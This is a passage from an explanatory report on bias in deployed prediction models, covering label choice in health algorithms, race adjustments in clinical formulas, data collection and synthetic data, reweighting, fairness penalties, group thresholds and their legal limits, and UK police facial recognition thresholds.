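It is also unclear whether the correction reached patients. Government Technology reported that in October 2019 New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the algorithm as Impact Pro, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The researchers had hoped to include the improvements in a later version. Obermeyer told the US Senate in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024),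 that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that many developers still presented cost predictions as predictions of health needs. He also told the senators that it was unclear whether this algorithm was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*.

### How to choose a label

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) turned this approach into a procedure in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. They had worked with dozens of organisations and found that systems with the wrong label were far more common than systems with the right label but unrepresentative data. These organisations may not be typical.

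The deployer first states the target, starting from the decision that the score informs. "Risk" is too vague a target. In an emergency department, for example, the decision is whom to assess first. An unnecessary early assessment does little harm, while a delay can be fatal, so the target is whether a patient has a condition that cannot wait. One hospital asked its doctors and nurses to list such conditions, then translated the list into diagnoses and test results. Its existing triage rule, which relied partly on how many resources a patient would probably use, caught more of these conditions in white patients than in black patients.

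The system may also need to predict whether the help will work. The care programmes assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, and measuring illness better does not test that assumption.

Next, the deployer finds out what the model actually predicts, which may require reading the vendor's documentation, and lists the alternatives. The *Playbook* gives several examples of labels that differ from their targets:

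| Use | Target | Label | Source of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking appointments | Patient chooses not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more barriers to attending |
| Preventive care | New disease | Diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding varies with the doctor, hospital and insurance |
| Discharge from hospital | Ability to live at home without help | Physical mobility score | Limited mobility is harder to manage on a low income |
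| Assessing knees | Severity of arthritis | Radiologist's reading of an X-ray | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

The developer then trains a model on each candidate label, keeping everything else the same, and tests each model against an independently measured outcome. The developer sorts people into bands by score and compares the groups' average outcomes within each band. If the averages match in every band, the score is calibrated to the target. The comparison matters most near the threshold, where the score determines who gets help. Using several outcomes is safer than using one, because even blood pressure readings exist only for people who came in to be measured.

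Finally, the developer checks whether the label's errors differ by group, which the benefit office can do with its random check of old claims. If the check covered 1,000 claims from each district and 15% were wrong, each sample would contain 150 wrong claims. If investigators had missed 20% of the wrong claims in one district and 60% in another, the standard errors would be about three and four percentage points, so the difference would be clear. The developer could then correct the scores with the formula above, but only if investigators had missed claims at random within each district.

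*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines labels that a language model assigned to LinkedIn data. The people the model wrongly left out of a category were better paid than those it included, and these omissions accounted for all of the bias in the resulting estimate. The usual check, measuring the labels' precision, could not reveal this, and a larger sample only made the wrong estimate look more certain. The study used the labels to explain an outcome, whereas a deployed system may be trained to predict them, but missed cases can distort training labels in the same way.

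### When no good label exists

The hospital could check its label against blood tests, but courts have no comparable test for whether a defendant reoffended. A tool meant to predict reoffending learns from rearrests, which depend on where police look as well as on what people do. Convictions have the same weakness because they usually begin with arrests. Surveys of victims can show how much crime an area has, but not which defendants committed it. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* therefore studied the problem by combining real rearrests with simulated reoffending. Such simulations show what would happen under an assumed pattern of policing, but a court cannot use them to correct an individual's score.

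A benefit office has a similar problem if its label records that a caseworker suspected a claim, as with the subjective labels in Amsterdam's welfare model. Unlike a court, the office can get better labels by checking a random sample of claims, though this takes staff time and some people with correct claims will be investigated.

Sometimes the label is missing for the people who most need help. One organisation in the *Playbook* wanted to find people with high blood sugar and offer them diet and exercise programmes. The common approach treats people without a test result as healthy, though some have never had access to a test. The organisation instead trained its model only on people with results, used it to score everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest scores. Early results disproportionately flagged patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods.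 The kits are essential because untested people may differ from tested people in ways that the records do not show.

A deployer that can neither find nor collect a suitable label may have to stop using the model.

### Race in clinical formulas

Doctors also use statistical formulas that adjust a result for the patient's race. These formulas have a few fixed terms and are not machine-learning models, and the usual correction removes a term rather than changing a label. The problem is related because these formulas can also give patients with equal needs different scores.

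One such formula uses the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how well the kidneys filter blood. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that older versions raised black patients' results by about 16%, on the theory that they had more creatinine because they had more muscle. Suppose patients qualify for a transplant waiting list when their result falls to 20. A black patient with an unadjusted result of 18 would score 20.9 and would not qualify until their kidneys got worse.

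In June 2022 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant policy, banned race-based formulas for estimating kidney function. The ban alone would have helped future candidates but not restored the waiting time that existing black candidates had lost. From January 2023 a second policy allowed them to recover that time, as OPTN's *Modify waiting time for candidates affected by race-inclusive estimated glomerular filtration rate* explains.

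Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them black. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports that by June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reported that the policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among black candidates. The extra time was not randomly assigned, so other changes may have contributed. The policy also did not increase the supply of kidneys, so moving some people up the queue moves others down.

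Missing laboratory records limited who could benefit. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that only 109 of 274 eligible black patients at one transplant centre received extra time. Of the rest, 104 lacked the necessary records, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

Removing race from a formula does not always help the disadvantaged group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied formulas that predict the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer, using data on 77,836 adults from the American South. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%), although slightly more of them developed it (1.5% against 1.3%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer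 by 74% among white participants but made no measurable difference among black participants, probably in part because their family histories were less complete.

A formula without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. Zink and colleagues found that such a formula underestimated black participants' cancer risk and overestimated white participants' risk. When they added race and let the weight of family history differ between the two groups, predictions moved closer to actual cancer rates in both. Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample, and their share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

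Adding race only slightly improved how well the formula ranked individuals. It ranked a random person who developed cancer above a random person who did not 61.3% of the time, up from 60.6%. Poor family records cannot explain most of the shift in who was flagged. Among people with no reported family history, the new formula gave black participants 38% higher odds of cancer than white participants. Even if one in ten of those black participants had an unreported family history that raised their odds by 80%, the group's average odds would rise by only about 8%. Zink and colleagues mention other likely causes, including unequal access to screening and care. The study therefore supports including race in this formula, but unequal data quality is only part of the reason to do so.

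Including race does not correct a bad label, however. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) tested a model that used race and ethnicity, among other features, to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Measured against a fuller record that also counted blood tests, the model underestimated risk in every group, most of all for black, Asian and Hispanic patients. People who rarely see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed, and including their race only helped the model predict that they would not have a diagnosis.

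## Adding or rebalancing training data

If the label is sound but a model still does badly for one group, the training data may have too few examples of that group. More data helps when the group is under-represented, the new cases resemble those the system handles in use, and their labels are accurate. All three conditions held for the book reviews that Chen and colleagues studied, where adding reviews of women's books alone could close the gap. If any condition fails, extra data can leave a gap unchanged or widen it.

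### More of the same data

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared two models that predict from American survey records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The newer model used 32 times as many records, but its gap between black and white people was wider.

| | 1994 survey | 2018 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| White high earners identified | 58.0% | 66.5% |
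| Black high earners identified | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

More records bring the model closer to the true probability for each kind of person, but people with the same job, age and education still earn different amounts, so some errors remain. Suppose a model with unlimited data gives everyone an exact probability of earning over $50,000, which is either 70% or 30%. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have a 70% probability, and the model predicts a high income for them and no one else. It misses 30% of group A's high earners and 63% of group B's. More records of the same kind cannot shrink this gap, because the probabilities are already correct.

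Ding and colleagues contrast this with tasks such as recognising faces, where the picture usually contains the answer and enough good examples can bring errors close to zero for everyone. IBM, for example, reported that errors on darker-skinned women fell tenfold after it retrained a face-analysis model on more varied pictures.

The comparison uses two different surveys taken 24 years apart, so it does not isolate the effect of dataset size. About 24% of people earned more than $50,000 in 1994, against 37% in the 2018 records. This difference helps explain the fall in accuracy, since a model that always answered "no" would have been right about 76% of the time in 1994 and 63% in 2018. But Chen and colleagues drew learning curves within a single income survey, and these also suggested that a gap, in their case between women and men, would remain even with unlimited data.

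### Data from elsewhere

A smaller set of local records can be more useful than a larger set from many places. When Ding and colleagues trained a separate income model for each American state, the models were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a single national model. The gap between the shares of white and black people predicted to earn over $50,000 was also slightly smaller, at 16.9 percentage points instead of 17.7.

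A hospital may have too few patients to train a model on its own records. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied whether such a hospital should add records from other hospitals. They used records from 12 American hospitals in a large intensive-care database to predict which patients would die. Each hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing.

Borrowed records reduce the random error that comes from a small sample, but they can also move the training data away from the hospital's own patients. As a simplified illustration, Shen and colleagues treat the distance between the training data and the patients in use as a weighted average:

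distance = (*n*₁/*n*) × *d*₁ + (1 − *n*₁/*n*) × *d*₂

Here *n*₁ is the number of the hospital's own records, *n* is the total number of records, *d*₁ measures how far the hospital's own records differ from the patients it will treat, and *d*₂ measures the same for the outside records. If the hospital adds 4,500 outside records to its own 1,500, the outside records get three quarters of the weight.

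One hospital in the study had a death rate of 1.9%, while most others had rates between 5% and 10%. If it pooled its records with an equal number from each of three hospitals whose rate was 8%, the combined rate would be about 6.5%. A model without information to distinguish the hospitals would tend to overestimate the risk of death for the first hospital's patients.

Adding training data from another hospital can improve a model's performance or worsen it. Shen and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Adding records from hospital 443 raised this chance by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

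To choose among sources of training data, researchers trained a second model to tell one hospital's records from another's. The better it could tell them apart, the greater the distance between the hospitals. Models trained at one hospital tended to perform worse at more distant ones, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.30, or about 9% of the variation in performance). Differences in the hospitals' mix of ages, sexes and races did not significantly predict performance, so a source with the right demographic mix may still be a poor match.

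At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the ranking measure from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The effect on subgroups was much less predictable. At hospital 443, the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups fell from 0.329 to 0.050 with data from the three most similar hospitals, but rose to 0.414 with a mixture of data from all the others. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals widened the gap from 0.198 to 0.448.

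Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the result at hospital 199, and the same doubt applies to the success at hospital 443. Accuracy in its worst-served subgroup rose from 0.583 to 0.833, a change that three patients could produce in a subgroup of 12. The study's evidence that the choice of data source affects overall performance is stronger than its evidence that choosing a similar source reliably closes a gap.

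A developer who wants to help one subgroup could choose data sources by their effect on that subgroup, which is how *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) frames the problem. But with 11 candidate hospitals, there are 2,048 possible combinations. If the developer tested them all on a few dozen patients, the best result could easily be due to chance.

### Shortcuts created by pooling

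Pooling can also create a misleading pattern that neither source contained. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained models to detect disease in four collections of chest X-rays. Pneumonia labels appeared on 6.8% of images in one collection and 1.3% in another. A model trained on both can reduce its average error by recognising which hospital an image came from and predicting pneumonia less often for images from the second. It will then miss more of the second hospital's pneumonia patients.

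Scanners and image processing leave traces that make an image's source easy to recognise. A model could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only a central square of 8 by 8 pixels.

Compton and colleagues compared models trained on data from one hospital with models trained on data from two, across every pairing and nine labels, for a total of 108 cases. They tested each model on both hospitals and recorded its accuracy for the worst-served of four groups (patients with and without the condition at each hospital). Adding the second hospital's data lowered this accuracy in 47 cases (43%), even though two of the four groups came from that hospital. In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients who could be classified correctly from their hospital alone and fell for the rest, as expected if the model relied on that shortcut.

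Some of the harm may come from keeping the threshold fixed. Adding training data from a hospital where few patients have the disease tends to lower a model's scores, so more sick patients fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold might catch some of them.

A common way to remove the shortcut is to discard healthy patients' images from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates match. In the pneumonia example, this would leave about 22,000 of the second hospital's 113,000 images. Among the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, balancing improved on pooling alone in 45, but it beat a model trained on one hospital in only 33 of those. Among the 61 cases where pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26, probably because it discarded useful data.

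### Balanced data

Developers also balance data by group, so that each group has the same number of examples. This does not guarantee equal accuracy, because one group's data may be harder to learn than another's. For example, under-representation could not fully explain why models did worse for some groups in the depression data that Aguirre and colleagues studied.

Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested whether training one model on several groups widens the gap in accuracy between them. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so a joint model may fit the easier group at the expense of the harder one. They compared the gap between models trained separately on each group with the gap in a single model trained on equal numbers from every group. In an artificial test with ordinary photographs, joint training enlarged the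 gap by a factor of 1.19 (±0.12) for a widely used network. It reduced the gap for a much simpler network, but that network was inaccurate for both groups.

The same effect appeared when a model had to sort photographs of faces into nine age brackets, even though the researchers gave each racial group the same number of pictures and the same spread of ages. (Annotators assigned the racial labels by looking at the pictures.) Joint training widened the gap between pictures labelled black and those of other groups in all but one comparison. In a test on household objects, it widened the gaps between the poorest quarter of homes and the richer ones.

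Bell and Sagun had left out some pictures of black people to make the groups equal in size. When they added these back, the group had about 1.6 times as many pictures as each of the others, and its gap with all of them narrowed. Sampling the existing pictures twice as often helped less, as one might expect, because repeated pictures add no new information. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they tested the remedy on only one model and task. They also found that the groups a model does poorly on depend partly on the model, so a developer has to train and test it before knowing whose data to collect.

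Training on balanced data can work much better than training on lopsided data. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated video trained on two sets of 1,104 examples. One set was balanced, and the other was 65% male, about 40% white and 11% black. Training on the balanced set generally led to better detection and smaller gaps between groups. However, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) cites a growing body of work in which balancing did not improve fairness or even reduced it.

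Groups may need different numbers of training examples to reach the same accuracy. On the simple learning curve used earlier (a floor plus 1/√*n*), a group with a floor of 10% reaches an error rate of 15% with 400 examples, while a group with a floor of 12% needs about 1,100. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) also notes that the mix of examples that best reduces a gap need not be exactly balanced. A developer should therefore collect more data for whichever group the model serves worst, as long as that group's error is still falling.

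### Synthetic data

When real cases are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones. An image generator trained on real X-rays can produce new ones from a description, such as "a woman with fluid in her lungs". This can help if the generator learns what a disease looks like mainly from a group with many examples in the training data and applies that to a group with few. But if the disease looks different in the group with few examples, the generated images of that group may be wrong.

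In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diagnostic models in three fields on both real and generated images. They then tested the models on real images, including some from other hospitals or countries.

Training with both generated images and random colour changes improved accuracy on tissue samples from a new hospital by 48.5% over training with neither. The improvement over colour changes alone was only 3.2%, so the colour changes, which require fewer resources, accounted for most of the gain. On chest X-rays from a new source, generated images improved the average ranking measure by 5.2% and reduced the gap between men and women by 44.6%.

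The largest gains were in dermatology. Ktena and colleagues, who mostly worked at Google, limited one sex to at most 100 training examples and tested the model on images from Australia. Generated images improved the detection of high-risk conditions by 63.5% and made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller. However, the generator had also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian population, so some of the benefit may have come from extra real data. They warn that synthetic images should complement the collection of real ones, not replace it.

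Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, generated 565,154 synthetic chest X-rays by pairing each real report with every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. The real data had 2,452 images for Asian patients, and the synthetic data had 97,903. Training on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards improved the average ranking measure by 6.5% across data from five institutions, while mixing the two improved it by only 2.7%.

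The first method also reduced the underdiagnosis gap by 19.3% on average. This gap is the difference between groups in how often the model labels patients healthy when they have a finding. But on images from the hospital that supplied the training data, the gap in the ranking measure between groups defined by sex and race stayed at 0.149. At another institution, the gap in that measure between groups defined by sex and age rose from 0.295 to 0.315, a change within the margin of error.

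Other results with synthetic data are also mixed. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, one model trained on synthetic images had a racial gap of 0.014 in the ranking measure, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real datasets. But in *SynthCraft*, adding synthetic records for ethnic groups to the training data for a model of heart attacks lowered performance both overall and within subgroups. The original model already did well for every group, so there was little to improve. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* cites reviews in which careless use of synthetic data made results worse for minorities while the overall figures improved.

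These experiments used stored data, so they do not show what happens to patients when doctors use such a model. A 2026 review, *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, reports that models trained on synthetic data have rarely been tested in clinical trials that follow new patients.

### What collection costs the people in the data

Collecting real data about people takes their time and reduces their privacy. To get more labelled claims from taxi drivers, a benefit office has to investigate more taxi drivers, most of whom may have done nothing wrong. Collecting more faces from a minority gives someone else more of that group's biometric data, and the resulting system may make the group easier to track. It is doubtful that more accurate recognition benefits people who did not want a camera to recognise them.

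Many developers have avoided the cost of asking for consent by copying pictures from the web. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, compared 27 earlier image datasets and found only four that mentioned consent from the people pictured. The creators of seven well-known datasets had withdrawn them.

Xiang and colleagues at Sony built a dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants agreed to the specific use of their pictures and described their own ancestry and pronouns. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, which for the median participant was 12 times the local minimum wage. The team also removed bystanders and details such as licence plates from the images.

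The team bought 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and spent another $450,000 or so on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to about $74 for each image in the final dataset, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it at least part-time over two to three years. The dataset is for testing models, and training a model usually takes far more images. Even at $10.75 each, a million images would cost almost $11 million.

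Consent also affects which pictures people supply. The participants tended to be close to the camera and in the centre of the frame, and models did better on many tasks with these pictures than with pictures from the web. A developer who tested only on this dataset could underestimate the model's errors after deployment.

A detailed test set can sometimes make it unnecessary to collect more training data. Xiang and colleagues found that systems for checking whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and traced the difference to greater variety in their hairstyles. A developer could try to make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more photographs of women.

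### Deciding whether to buy more data

Developers with a modest budget can get more useful data by planning what to collect. In *Designing Data*, Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write down the mix of people and conditions they expected, compare it with the data as it arrived, and then look for cases unfamiliar to the trained model. They tried this on a model that used a phone's motion sensors to work out how people held it while texting. Models trained on the more varied data worked better across combinations of groups than models trained on similar amounts of less targeted data. They tested the method on only one fairly harmless task, but it requires few resources to try.

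The developer also needs enough real test cases, but *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) points out that these are often scarce for the same group that lacks training data. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), an X-ray model scored 0.878 on the ranking measure for one subgroup when tested on 51 real images, but 0.783 when tested on 211. The margin of error around the first score did not include the second. A hospital relying on the smaller test could therefore have concluded that it had no problem to fix.

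A developer can decide in these steps:

1. Check a random sample of the group's labels against an independent measure. If the labels are wrong, spend the money on correcting them.
2. Draw the group's learning curve. If its error has levelled off, look for better features or a different model.
3. List the people and conditions the system will meet in use, and count how many examples of each the data contains. Give priority to those that are both rare in the data and badly served by the model.
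4. Collect new cases where the system will be used, if possible. Before buying from elsewhere, get a sample, compare its outcome rates with local ones, and see how easily a simple model can tell the two sources apart.
5. Buy a small batch and train the model with and without it. For comparison, also train with an equal number of ordinary cases, which shows whether the choice of data made the difference.
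6. Test each version on new, real cases from the place of use. If the group's error rate is around 20%, a test on 400 of its members gives a margin of about four percentage points either way, while 50 members give a margin of 11.
7. Buy the rest only if the group's own error falls by more than that uncertainty and no other group's error rises appreciably. A gap can also close because the model has become worse for everyone else.

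## Adjusting the model and its decision threshold

If more data will not close a gap, or nobody can collect it, developers can change how the model learns from the records they have, or deployers can change how they use the model's score. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) sorts these corrections into those made to the data before training, to the model during training, and to the output after training. Most of them require the developer to know which group each person in the training data belongs to. Corrections to the output often require the deployer to know this for every new person too.

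### Reweighting the examples

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, gave each example the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of the data that the combination would make up if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Suppose group A is 60% of the data, half of all labels are positive, and positive examples from group A make up 36% of the data. Each of those positive examples from group A gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.36 ≈ 0.83.

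| Examples | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 36% | 30% | 0.83 |
| Group A, negative | 24% | 30% | 1.25 |
| Group B, positive | 14% | 20% | 1.43 |
| Group B, negative | 26% | 20% | 0.77 |

Before weighting, 60% of group A and 35% of group B have a positive label. After weighting, both figures are 50%, so group membership by itself no longer helps the model predict the label.

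Reweighting helps if the difference in labels between groups is an accident of data collection. If the groups really differ, reweighting makes the model learn something false. If the labels are wrong, it corrects the totals but not the individual records. In the résumé experiment described earlier, deleting the records of rejected older applicants evened out the callback rates in a similar way, but the models still favoured unsuitable younger applicants.

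Weights can also have little effect on large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2019) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the weights' influence faded as training went on. A network flexible enough to fit every example will fit the low-weight examples as well as the high-weight ones. Reweighting suits simpler models trained on tables of records, such as the welfare model that Amsterdam reweighted before trying it on real applications.

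### Penalising the gap during training

Training normally looks for the model with the lowest error. The developer can have it minimise this sum instead:

error + λ × gap between groups

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to narrow the gap. Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time with a gap of 12 percentage points, and another is wrong 11% of the time with a gap of four. The second has the lower total of error plus λ times the gap once λ exceeds 0.125. With a constraint, the developer instead sets a limit, such as a gap of at most five points, and looks for the most accurate model within it. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) showed how to do this with ordinary training software, by repeatedly retraining the model with different weights on the examples.

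The finished model does not need anyone's group as an input. However, the penalty applies to the gap between groups in the training data, which may be smaller than the gap on new cases, especially if a group has few examples.

### Moving the threshold

The deployer can also leave the model unchanged and set a different threshold for each group. In another version of the benefit office example, each group has 1,000 claimants and the model works less well for group B.

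| | Wrong claims caught, A | Wrong claims caught, B | Correct claims flagged, A | Correct claims flagged, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Higher threshold for B | 240 (80%) | 70 (70%) | 140 (20%) | 180 (20%) |
| Higher threshold for B, and a lottery in A | 210 (70%) | 70 (70%) | 140 (20%) | 180 (20%) |

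With the higher threshold, 90 fewer people in group B receive a groundless letter, and the false positive rates become equal. It also creates a gap between the groups in the share of wrong claims caught, because the model still ranks group B's claims less accurately.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to equalise both rates between groups, if necessary by making some decisions at random. In the last row of the table, the office ignores the score for a randomly chosen sixth of group A's claims and flags one in five of those at random. That leaves group A's false positive rate at 20% and lowers the share of its wrong claims that are caught to 70%.

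Before moving a threshold, the deployer needs to know which rate it wants to equalise. Waller and colleagues define the "true positive rate" as the share of positive predictions that are correct, but that is precision. Hardt, Price and Srebro's rule concerns the actual true positive rate, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the system identifies. A team that used the wrong definition could equalise precision and widen the gap in true positive rates.

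### Which method works best

Researchers have published hundreds of methods that they say improve on this simple threshold adjustment. Cruz and Hardt (2024) tested that claim in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, using thousands of model evaluations on several tabular datasets. At every level of fairness, measured by the gap in error rates, adjusting the thresholds of a good ordinary model was at least as accurate as any other method they could run.

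Cruz and Hardt traced the earlier claims to two faults in the comparisons. A new method often came with a stronger underlying model, so it would have been more accurate even without a fairness correction. The methods also left gaps of different sizes, and a method that leaves a gap of five points will naturally be more accurate than one that closes it completely. Cruz and Hardt dealt with both faults by "unprocessing" each corrected model, which means choosing the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible with no fairness requirement. They could then compare the underlying models directly, take the best one, and adjust its thresholds to produce any gap they chose.

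This is a good reason for developers with tabular data to build the most accurate model first and correct it afterwards. The result does not cover images or text, and it assumes the recorded labels are correct. Threshold adjustment also works best when the deployer knows each person's group and is allowed to use that information, which is often not the case.

Results on medical images have been less encouraging. In *MEDFAIR* (2023), Zong, Yang and Hospedales compared corrections across a range of imaging datasets and found that none did significantly better than ordinary training. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined whether a correction that works at one hospital also works at another. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models and tested them on datasets from other places, and also ran tests on skin and eye images.

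Models can often infer a patient's race, sex or age from an X-ray and use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Corrections that discouraged this narrowed the gaps between groups on new patients from the original source, often with little loss of accuracy. This improvement often disappeared at other hospitals, and the model with the smallest gap at the original source was not reliably the fairest there. Models that carried less information about the patient's group tended to be fairer at other hospitals, so a developer who plans to sell to many hospitals might choose a model on that basis instead. A hospital that buys a "debiased" model still has to measure the gap on its own patients.

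Corrections may also fail because developers divide people into the wrong groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues applied the same methods to images and text, changing only how they divided people into groups. Some divisions gave worse results than no correction. The best way to help one group was sometimes to apply the correction to a different set of groups, so a gap between men and women does not prove that the developer should correct by sex.

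### Levelling down

The last row of the benefit office's table is an example of levelling down. The two groups have equal error rates because the office does worse on group A, where it misses 30 more wrong claims, and nobody in group B gains anything.

Fairness methods can also make predictions worse without a deliberate lottery. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) found that common fairness methods for image models narrowed gaps between groups by making predictions worse for every group, especially the one that had the best predictions. A large network may already fit its training data almost perfectly for every group. A fairness penalty then has almost no training error to shift between groups, and mostly interferes with learning.

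Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to levelling down on principle. They blame the definition of fairness as a small gap between groups, which treats a loss to one group as equivalent to a gain for the other. In medicine, where an accurate result is valuable in itself, levelling down harms patients and benefits no one. They add that it shows too little concern for the people affected, can stigmatise the group it is meant to help, and uses up an opportunity to improve that group's position. They would rather set a minimum standard, such as a share of cancers that a screening model must catch in every group, and require the developer to bring the worst-served group up to it.

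One reply is that inequality can be bad even when removing it helps no one, a view the philosopher Larry Temkin has long defended. Someone who holds this view can still oppose levelling down, because they may think a missed cancer matters more than equality. A more practical reply is that many systems ration something, so a loss to one group can benefit someone in another. If a care programme has 100 places, giving one to a sicker patient from group B takes it from someone in group A.

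It also matters who is harmed by an error. If the 30 extra wrong claims that the office misses in group A are overpayments, the public loses money, but if they are underpayments, the claimants do. Minimum standards have the same difficulty. If the office had to catch 80% of wrong claims in each group, it would go back to the lower threshold for group B and send 90 more groundless letters to the people it meant to help.

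Another argument for a strict limit on the gap is that a developer that can't sell a model until it works equally well for everyone has a reason to pay for better data on the group the model serves worst. This only works if the rule also rejects models that meet the limit by getting worse, so a deployer should ask for each group's error rates before and after a correction, as well as the gap between them.

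### Where the law restricts group thresholds

The method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison is also the most likely to be illegal. Since 1991, American law has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race or sex, so a lower threshold for black applicants would be hard to defend outside the special credit programmes the law permits.

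Under Britain's Equality Act, treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic is direct discrimination, as Waller and colleagues explain. Except in the case of age, an organisation generally cannot justify this by pointing to a good purpose. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed employers to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man in some circumstances, but they must consider the man's own case rather than apply the preference automatically, as a fixed threshold would.

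Reweighting and penalties carry less legal risk because the finished model treats people with the same features the same way. Some risk remains because someone may argue that the developer considered race when designing the model. A single threshold for everyone avoids this problem and can still change the gap between groups considerably.

### A threshold raised and lowered again

British police use the Police National Database to identify people from pictures, such as stills from a security camera. Software made by Cognitec compares each picture with about 19 million photographs of people in custody and returns possible matches. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 such searches a month. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews the match and must look for other evidence before acting on it.

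The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. If the person was in the database, the software returned the right face in over 99% of searches. It did much worse when the person was not in the database. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the false match rates for these searches as 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that, at some settings, false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for black women as for white women.

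Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to reconstruct how the police responded. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold for a possible match. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the change the following month.

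At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. That drop alone doesn't show how many of the 10,500 lost results would have included the right person. The change would have mainly spared the police wasted work if most were false matches, but left offenders unidentified if many were correct. The council could have checked by running a sample of searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counting the correct matches that disappeared.

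Separate thresholds for each group were not a realistic alternative. An officer would have had to guess a stranger's ethnicity from a blurred picture, and the police would have been openly applying different standards by race.

Pete Fussey, who reviewed the London police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. Police could answer that a possible match is only a lead, and that a false one does little harm if an officer discards it. Their case for the lower threshold therefore depends on officers catching false matches.

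#### How the human checks worked

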